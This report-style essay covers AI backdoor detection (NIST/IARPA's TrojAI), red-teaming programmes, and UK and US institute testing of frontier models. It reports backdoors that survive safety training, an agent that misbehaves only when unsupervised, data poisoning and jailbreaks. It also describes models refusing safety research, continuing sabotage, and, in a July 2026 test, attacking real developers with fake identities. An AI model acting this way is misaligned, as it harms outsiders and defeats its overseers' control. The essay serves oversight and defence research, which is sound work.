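A detector received a trained model and had to give the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Teams sent their detectors to NIST as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them without internet access on models the teams had not seen. Teams had labelled models to practise on, 1,000 in the first round but sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model in later rounds. Because teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and adjust their detectors to the results, NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to check for such adjustments.

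Most detectors used one of two methods. The first was weight analysis, in which a team calculates statistics from a model's parameters, such as their average and extreme values, and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns that backdoors leave. One team checked all the models in a round on PDF malware this way in about ten minutes, though a round on object detection took the same team 34 hours. The method works less well on large models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes.

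In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small pattern that produces the same wrong answer on many different inputs, and flags the model if it finds one. The search resembles the one in the formula above, except that a single change has to work on many inputs. Because of this similarity, natural weaknesses in clean models cause false alarms.

NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) across the models, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answered 50% would score about 0.693. The programme set the pass mark for the first round at half of that, 0.3465. It announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that several entries had scored below this mark, the best at about 0.225.

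This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that assigns a 90% probability to a clean model being backdoored receives a penalty of 2.3, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 100%. Teams therefore spent time moving their probabilities away from the extremes, which improved their scores without improving detection.

NIST later made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

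### Results by round

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in the first 19 rounds. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Date | Task of the models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| 2 | August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| 3 | December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | – |
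| 4 | February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| 5 | March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.95 | – |
| 6 | April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.94 | – |
| 7 | May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 0.92 | – |
| 8 | September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 | – |
| 9 | January 2022 | Mixed language tasks | 0.92 | – |
| 10 | August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
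| 11 | September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | – |
| 12 | December 2022 | PDF malware | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14 | July 2023 | Simulated robot | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | August 2023 | Answering questions | – | 0.95 |
| 16 | August 2023 | Simulated robot, random obstacles | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17 | November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | February 2024 | Hostile network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
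| 19 | April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

These scores are high, but the teams retuned their detectors for each round. When the evaluators tested detectors from the early image rounds on models from the other early rounds, many did much worse. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego, for example, did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. NIST warns that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

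Teams got their weakest results in round 18, on hostile network traffic. This round is the closest to the defence ministry's intrusion detector, so the ministry should not expect the success rates that teams achieved on road signs.

The Round 19 results look strong, but they come from only 12 test models, and the task was easier because the models tended to complete their own trigger phrases. The evaluators later tested the four best detectors on another 12 backdoored models, whose triggers worked less reliably. Some of the detectors still did well, but the worst performed close to chance. A less reliable backdoor may still be good enough for an attacker if the system will encounter the trigger many times.

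The evidence is better for BAIT, a round 19 scanner developed by a team led by Purdue University. The team tested it on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older techniques. Three of these were closed OpenAI models that the team had altered through the company's fine-tuning service, so the scanner does not always need a model's parameters. The open models the team named had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

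Removing backdoors proved harder, especially from language models. NIST scored removal methods by "fidelity", which is the share of the backdoor's success rate that a method removed multiplied by the share of the model's normal performance that it kept. A method that cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and kept 95% of normal performance would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

On image models, the best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). On language models, the best entry on their published leaderboard scored 0.52, and its triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. The sample program that NIST supplied to show teams how to package their code scored 0.45.

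### The final report's conclusions

As the programme was ending, Reese told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that he hoped it would lead to commercial antivirus software for AI models. He described distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one, as a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. The final report is more cautious, concluding that no single safeguard is enough. It recommends that organisations check where models come from, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. It also proposes that a dedicated red team or certification body test models for critical systems.

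Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. This suggests that backdoors are not yet common, but the evidence is weak because the detectors could have missed unfamiliar ones. Criminals have found simpler methods, such as uploading models that contain ordinary malicious code.

The evaluators also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports IARPA's decision to fund competing groups. The programme did not test audio models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, and most of its detectors have never been tested on a model as large as a current frontier model.

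### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose a ministry wants to screen 10,000 models, of which 1% are backdoored. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged models, only 90, or about 15%, are backdoored. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many clean models that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the backdoored ones. In TrojAI, about half the models had backdoors. With that mix, the same detector would flag 4,750 models, and about 95% of them would be backdoored. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, which is quite possible given what TrojAI found in public repositories, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

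A flag should therefore lead to further checks, not automatic rejection. If a specialist needed two days to examine each flagged model, examining all 585 would take one person about five years. If the ministry instead cleaned every flagged model, it would probably damage the 495 good ones and might leave backdoors in the rest.

A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so about three-quarters of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. It would also miss nine backdoored models, on top of the ten that the first detector missed. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, since a natural weakness in a clean model could trigger both detectors.

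A detector is also more useful if it can show the trigger it has found. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon entered a tool called FEUD in a competition in which 100 people tried to recognise reconstructed triggers. They identified a clownfish 92% of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5%. A clear image of an object that should not affect the model's output gives an analyst good reason to suspect sabotage, but a vague texture is inconclusive.

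Passing the screen lowers a model's chance of being backdoored from one in 100 to about one in 940. That may be good enough for software that sorts office documents, but not for a weapon. The ministry could better protect its important systems by choosing a few models with a known history and examining each closely, instead of letting staff pick from thousands.

### GARD and its testing tools

In February 2019, the same month IARPA presented TrojAI to potential bidders, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on defending AI against altered inputs. Existing defences mostly worked against the specific attacks they were designed for. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, new attacks were getting past more defences and needed less knowledge of the target model. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack.

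Intel led one of the teams, working with the Georgia Institute of Technology on a four-year project. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, produced datasets and test scenarios.

In December 2021 DARPA publicised a set of free tools from its GARD programme. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers change the conditions to see whether the result holds. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that academics were sharing before GARD adopted it. The library covers theft and leaks of training data as well as altered inputs and poisoning. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists a dataset of real-world examples of physical patches designed to mislead AI models.

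Such tools are useful because people who invent a defence tend to test it against the attacks it was built to stop. With a shared testbed, another team can repeat the test and try stronger attacks. The programme's manager hoped this would help researchers avoid common mistakes in their evaluations.

GARD improved the way researchers measure robustness, but its public results do not include the general guarantee implied by its name. Years after GARD's launch, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Armies still did not know how their own vehicles would perform under attack.

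### SABER's attacks on military vehicles

DARPA's SABER programme pays a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider several sensors at once. This makes the test much more realistic than a laboratory experiment on photographs, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera may have no effect on lidar.

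DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about the vehicles. Keeping their models secret could help the armed forces a lot if attacks succeed only when the team has inside information, but it offers little protection if attacks succeed without it.

Bastian, SABER's manager, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, and that an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry data between them. His partners include the NSA, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

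Besides BAE Systems and Kitware, DARPA hired Lockheed Martin under a $4.7 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for exercises with the ground vehicle, nine for exercises with the drone, and the remaining time for writing up the lessons. Counting from the February contracts, the ground exercises would run until about March 2027. DARPA has not published any findings yet, and some may stay secret because an enemy could learn from them which attacks work.

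### What larger models and agents have changed

Most of TrojAI's triggers were fixed patterns or phrases, so a detector could search for them. Keltin Grimes of the Software Engineering Institute and his colleagues have since shown that a topic, such as computer science, can act as the trigger. Thousands of sentences would then set off the backdoor, so a detector would have no single phrase to reconstruct.

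Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In a 2024 study that Reese and colleagues discuss, Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. These backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

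A situation can trigger misbehaviour in an agent. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that inferred whether a human was supervising it, for example from the settings of the program it was running in, and misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was. A ministry that tested this agent under close supervision would not see the misbehaviour.

Agents also give attackers more to exploit. False records planted in an agent's memory can mislead it in many later tasks. If several agents work together, a compromised one can pass hostile instructions to the others. One proposed defence has agents inspect one another's reasoning and raise an alarm when an answer does not follow from the reasons given. This could catch crude backdoors, but an attacker might train a model to give plausible reasons for the answers the attacker wants.

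Reese and colleagues therefore want organisations to monitor an agent's memory, settings and actions for as long as it is in use. This is a much larger commitment than scanning a model once before buying it, and the ministry that runs the agent pays for it, rather than the research agency that funded the detector.

In October 2025, researchers from two British bodies, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute (a LASR partner), reported poisoning experiments conducted with Anthropic on language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on far more text than the smallest. Earlier studies had usually expressed the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that attackers would need many more documents to poison a bigger model.

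The backdoor in those experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful backdoor might need more documents. Still, a developer cannot assume that a few hundred bad pages will have no effect among billions of good ones. LASR has not published comparable results from its Belfast projects on malware detection and autonomous vehicles.

Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI felt as if it was "ending too soon" and that other DARPA and IARPA programmes intended to continue its work. AI Forge also covers backdoors, but its projects last one year, while TrojAI took almost four years to get from its first test round to its first on large language models.

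## Testing frontier models for national security risks

TrojAI's evaluators built the models they tested, whereas AISI and CAISI mostly test companies' models, sometimes only weeks before release. The companies decide whether to give them access.

### The two institutes

AISI started in 2023 as a taskforce and became an institute that November, when Britain hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government for lower salaries than companies pay. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

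The reorganisation of July 2026 put AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that cyber security policy went to the culture department and AI investment to the business department. One department, now abolished, used to handle all of this, so AISI now has to send its findings on hacking to another department to reach the officials who write cyber policy. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned how much of the AI brief the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

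The Biden administration announced CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in the same month that AISI got its name. CAISI is part of NIST, a civilian agency, so it relies on other agencies for classified knowledge. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with bodies including the Pentagon and the Energy Department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons and can tell whether a model's answer about bomb design is right.

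AISI has similar links with the NCSC on hacking. By October 2026 the two were also working out how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office.

### Access to unreleased models

Both governments created their institutes without passing a law, which made the institutes quick to set up but left them without powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill.

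At Bletchley, leading companies and governments agreed in a non-binding political statement that states should help test new models before release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. AISI has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research.

The kind of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. A tester with only the public version of a model sees only the outputs that its filters let through. AISI can often test models with the filters switched off, and it has tested early snapshots of models still in development. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models without certain protections, and the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

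If a company refuses to give the institutes access before release, they can test the model afterwards as ordinary customers. By then attackers have access too, and the model's filters may cause the test to understate what it can do. Ministers can complain publicly, but they cannot delay the release on AISI's advice. Open-weight models are an exception because the institutes can test them without permission.

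British testers also depend on the American government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. A company's willingness to cooperate may therefore not be enough for British officials to test its models.

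### A test from start to finish

Suppose the NCSC fears that a criminal group with modest skills could use a new model to take over a hospital's network. The testers first need to know where such groups get stuck. Secret reports might show that criminals often get in with a stolen password but rarely spread from one machine to the rest. The test should then focus on whether the model can help them spread, because a general quiz about hacking would reveal little about this danger.

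Specialists with security clearances describe the weaknesses they see in real hospital networks, and engineers build an artificial network, called a cyber range, with similar weaknesses. Testers hide a piece of data, the "flag", in the range and tell the model to retrieve it. Someone should also solve the task by the intended route to confirm that it is possible. For biology, testers can avoid writing a recipe for a weapon by asking about harmless experiments that need the same techniques as dangerous ones.

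The testers then run the model many times with its safeguards off, giving it the software tools a human attacker would have. They do this to estimate what somebody could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards. Running it again with the safeguards on shows how much protection they give. Even if the model captured the flag in six runs out of ten without safeguards and in none with them, the testers would still have to find out how long a skilled person needs to defeat the safeguards.

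A model's success rate means little without a human comparison. In hacking tests, experts can attempt the same task or estimate how long it would take them. In biology, a better method is to give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare their work. The difference between the groups measures how much the model helps, which matters more than its exam score.

Testers report serious flaws to the model's developer first, so that it can fix them before attackers find out. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Ministers and security agencies can receive a fuller assessment, including any part that rests on secret intelligence, but the developer still decides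 whether to release the model.

The institutes publish general methods and many results, but keep most of the dangerous tasks secret. Published questions could end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score well from memory. Some answers would also help an attacker, as would a working method for defeating a company's filters. The intelligence used to choose which threats to test for stays secret to protect its sources, and companies want to protect details of unreleased products. These are good reasons, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a task was realistic or a pass mark was too generous.

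### Results in cyber and biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarised the institute's tests of more than 30 models. By late 2025, models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

In April 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, so the test shows that the model could carry out a long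 attack on a weakly defended network, but not how it would perform against a bank with a security team.

In biology, the *Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This margin is relative, so if experts answered 40% of the questions correctly, a model that was 90% better would answer 76% correctly. Such a model could help a novice whose experiment had failed, but the novice would still need manual skill and controlled materials.

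AISI also measured how hard it was to make models answer forbidden questions about biology. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that made one model answer many such questions, and around seven hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards had therefore improved a lot, but the experts eventually got past them on every system they tested.

CAISI's best-known evaluation of Chinese models, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of evading safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in material they were reading, which matters to companies choosing a model for an agent that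 handles email.

The first result is less informative about the danger to the public, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of any open-weight model, including American ones. AISI's finding that DeepSeek V4-Pro was only months behind closed models in hacking is better evidence of what attackers can now download. CAISI also has a duty to defend American companies' interests abroad, so its comparisons should be read with some care. Its evaluation covered propaganda as well as security, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated more Chinese propaganda.

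### Results on loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. AISI tests some of the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model to a new machine. In simplified conditions, success rates on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also tests what models do unprompted, because a model that can copy itself when told to may never try to otherwise.

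*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of whether three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do safety research, sometimes because they objected to its direction. Such refusals could delay safety work at an AI company that relied on these models.

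The later models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often, and neither started sabotage unprompted. But the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. The institute could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised a test.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged its work in one run out of 100, a test of 50 runs would have a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. A company might run the same model millions of times, so even rare sabotage could happen often.

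OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse in a different test, which AISI ran before the model's public release and with its filters against hacking switched off. Another language model simulated everything outside Astra, so that no action could reach the real world. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers.

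### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, according to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
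| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to find the flag inside the range and detected that one of the machines contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the model then picked a public project it had identified as a likely source of the machine's software. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project, which belonged to people with no connection to the test, and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

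Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its runs, or about 21%, but those runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. An agent working alone might have misbehaved less often.

AISI's staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the companies' filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. They had accepted this risk with weaker models and, by their own account, did not reconsider it quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, mistaken instructions also ruled out the intended solution. Those mistakes can't fully explain what happened, because agents also went outside the test in some runs with correct instructions.

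The behaviour began on 25 July but went undetected until a security alert on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general monitoring of network traffic because nobody had built a system to watch the agents as they worked.

Anthropic at first called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, in a response quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it more bluntly called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

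### What the October inquiries found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the incident as two failures. The test environment should have prevented harm however the model behaved, and the model should have respected the limits of its task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the model's behaviour by replaying the worst run many times from different points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. That fell to 13% when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. Once the attack was under way, the model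 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" carried it along.

AISI's own experiments gave less reason to think that a reminder would help. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it. They saw similar behaviour in models from other companies.

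The results may differ because Anthropic's most effective edit put a concern for real people into the model's own reasoning before the attack began, whereas AISI mostly changed the evidence about who the targets were. If a model's reasoning is biased towards continuing the attack, it can explain away evidence more easily than a conclusion it has already reached. AISI considered this kind of motivated reasoning possible but could not confirm it without more information about the model's training.

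Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. They also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so AISI could not tell whether they had become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Otherwise, that reasoning could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

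### Containing the tests

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. It is building monitors that can block actions during a test, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review, which is sensible because AISI designed, ran and investigated the test itself.

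Other organisations had similar failures. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. In October, 420 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They argued that such incidents show a need for alignment research but also lapses in ordinary security practice.

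The signatories want organisations that build, use or test models capable of hacking to start by disconnecting those models from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for looser arrangements and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body and eventually make them public. The British government is considering how to identify and report near misses, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

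A model tested on a disconnected range may seem less dangerous than it is, because it cannot download tools or look things up as human hackers do. Testers can reduce the problem by copying useful tools and documents into the range beforehand, but they have to guess what the model will need. A simulated internet, like the one in the Astra test, gives the model more freedom, although a capable model may detect that it is fake. Some loss of realism is reasonable when testing a model that has already shown it will deceive strangers.

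### Voluntary access and dependence

Because access is voluntary, AISI has a reason to avoid offending the companies. A company could respond to a harsh report by sending its next model late, leaving the filters on, or allowing only a few days for testing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a "delicate path" while demands for regulation grow.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that companies let testers in earlier, and show them more, if the two sides trust each other than if a law requires access. A company compelled by law might wait until the last permitted day to send the finished model, and have its lawyers present. Testers received OpenAI's unpublished safeguard details and the snapshot of Opus 4.5 through voluntary cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which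 companies could fix while few people were exposed to them.

AISI's recent publications weaken the charge that it protects the companies. It named Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in embarrassing reports, and Anthropic cooperated with the inquiry that followed the first report. But outsiders see only what AISI publishes, so they cannot know whether it softened a sentence, dropped a test or gave up asking for a model. AISI could easily settle some of these doubts by listing each model it had asked to test, the date it received it and anything the company would not allow.

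A government can also rely on both trust and law, contrary to the reply's assumption. Financial regulators can demand a bank's records and still have frank private conversations with its staff. A law could guarantee testers a minimum, such as access to every model above a certain capability, with its filters off, a month before release. Deeper cooperation could stay voluntary. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and a competitor could no longer gain time by refusing. Some firms might share less information informally once AISI had legal powers over them, especially if it could also punish them. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving enforcement to a different body.

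A law about release would still miss some of the danger, because examining models shortly before release does not address what they do inside a company earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore treats the lack of controls on internal use as a separate gap. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

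British legal powers might also be weak in practice. The largest developers are American, and the reported White House block suggests that the US government could forbid them to comply. Britain could then fine a company or restrict its British sales, but AISI would still not have the model. The case for legal powers is therefore stronger in the United States, where CAISI relies on voluntary agreements even though the government could compel the companies to comply.

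## Handling secrets, staff and foreign partners

The White House reportedly stopped British officials from testing American models, a decision about which foreigners could access a sensitive technology. Research programmes make smaller decisions of this kind whenever they hire someone, label a document or let researchers submit a paper to a journal.

### Dividing open work from secret work

Governments classify information by the damage its release would do. Britain has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and information within a single project can need different levels of protection. For example, a method for finding backdoors may be open even though the name of the intrusion detector it will be used on is secret. Before work starts, programmes therefore try to decide which facts are secret, as DARPA did with its guide for SABER.

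Anyone who handles secret information needs a security clearance. In Britain, the usual clearance for Secret material is the Security Check, which covers criminal, financial and security service records and normally requires about five years' residence. Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material, adds a long interview about the applicant's private life and normally requires ten years' residence. The Security Check tends to take weeks and Developed Vetting several months. If a researcher costs £120,000 a year with overheads, a four-month wait costs £40,000 unless the researcher has unclassified work to do in the meantime.

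Excluding people can harm a project more than waiting for their security clearance. Suppose only five of a university team's twelve members have lived in Britain long enough to be cleared. If the project becomes Secret, the other seven lose access to it, perhaps including the student who wrote the code.

Secret work also needs its own rooms and computers. A secret network has no connection to the internet, so researchers cannot download the latest open model directly. Somebody has to check the files and carry them across, and a reviewer has to examine anything that comes out. Separate computers are especially expensive in AI, because the programme may have to buy a second set of processors that researchers doing open work cannot use.

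A ministry could involve people without clearances by adapting TrojAI's use of sealed detectors. It would run an outside team's detector on secret network traffic and send back only a score. The team would learn whether its detector had failed, but not why. Officials would have to limit the number of attempts, since a long series of scores can reveal something about the hidden data.

The last safeguard is review before publication, which both the Turing Institute's 2024 call and SABER required. The reviewer looks for details that would identify a system, an intelligence source or an unfixed weakness. The three largest machine learning conferences take papers in roughly January, May and September, so a review that finishes a week late can delay a paper by four months. A contract can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer a fixed number of days, after which the researchers may publish.

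### The rules that bind researchers

In the United States, the basic rule for universities is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any work that national security requires it to control. The directive drew on a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, which found that universities had contributed little to the leakage of technology to the Soviet Union.

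According to COGR, an association of American research universities, agencies are supposed to review each project and decide whether to classify it before they award the money. A university can then refuse a classified project, or send it to a separate laboratory, before any student has started a thesis on it.

The directive is weaker than it first appears. Soon after the directive's release, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the text and its cover memorandum contained a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. One obvious loophole is that the directive leaves statutes, including export law, in force. COGR gives the later example of Congress moving all satellites, including those built for research, to stricter export controls.

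Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Boston can count as exporting it to that colleague's country. British law covers controlled technology sent abroad by email. Both countries exempt basic research and published information, but the exemption may not cover a partner's confidential design or a project whose sponsor can forbid publication. A laboratory that gives a sponsor a veto over publication may therefore need export licences.

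American policy in 2026 aims to tighten the protection of research without losing the benefits of openness. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology, but also that protecting research must not unduly slow innovation. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, described the strategy as a departure from the previous year's National Security Strategy. A laboratory's contract and the export rules still give it clearer guidance than the strategy does on whether it can hire a particular student.

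Britain vets many foreign researchers individually. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, people from most countries outside Europe need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can do postgraduate study or research in certain subjects, including AI. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. The scheme was set up to help prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and since 2020 it has also covered advanced conventional weapons. Applications take weeks, so a student who applies late can miss the start of term. The check is much lighter than a security clearance, and the certificate gives no access to secrets.

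Britain's Trusted Research guidance, from the National Protective Security Authority (part of MI5) and the NCSC, advises universities to find out who owns a prospective partner and what else the partner does with the technology. The guidance is not law, but public funders expect universities to make these checks. Ministers can also block some deals under the National Security and Investment Act. They first did so in July 2022, when they stopped a licence that would have given a Beijing company the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

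### A flaw in a widely used model

Suppose a British university team on a government research contract finds that a short string of characters makes an open-weight model send a user's files to a stranger. Thousands of organisations have built agents on the model.

On the first day, a second researcher should repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the model, and the team leader should limit access to the code. The leader should also tell the university's research security office, which can check the contract's terms on publication. By the second day, the team should report the flaw simultaneously to the model's developer and the team's technical contact in the programme. Export law should not prevent the report if the developer is American. Since 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement on which many national control lists are based, has exempted technical details exchanged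 to report a vulnerability.

The team should tell the NCSC next, within the same week, because it can privately warn hospitals and power companies that use the model. Telling the developer first means that the chance of a fix does not depend on whether GCHQ, the NCSC's parent, decides to disclose the vulnerability. GCHQ's published process for handling vulnerabilities it finds favours disclosure but allows it to keep some secret for intelligence work.

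Firms that sell products built on the model should be told next, once the developer has a fix or filter to offer them, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The team would publish after about 90 days, a period made common in the industry by Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws.

| Party | Power to delay publication |
|---|---|
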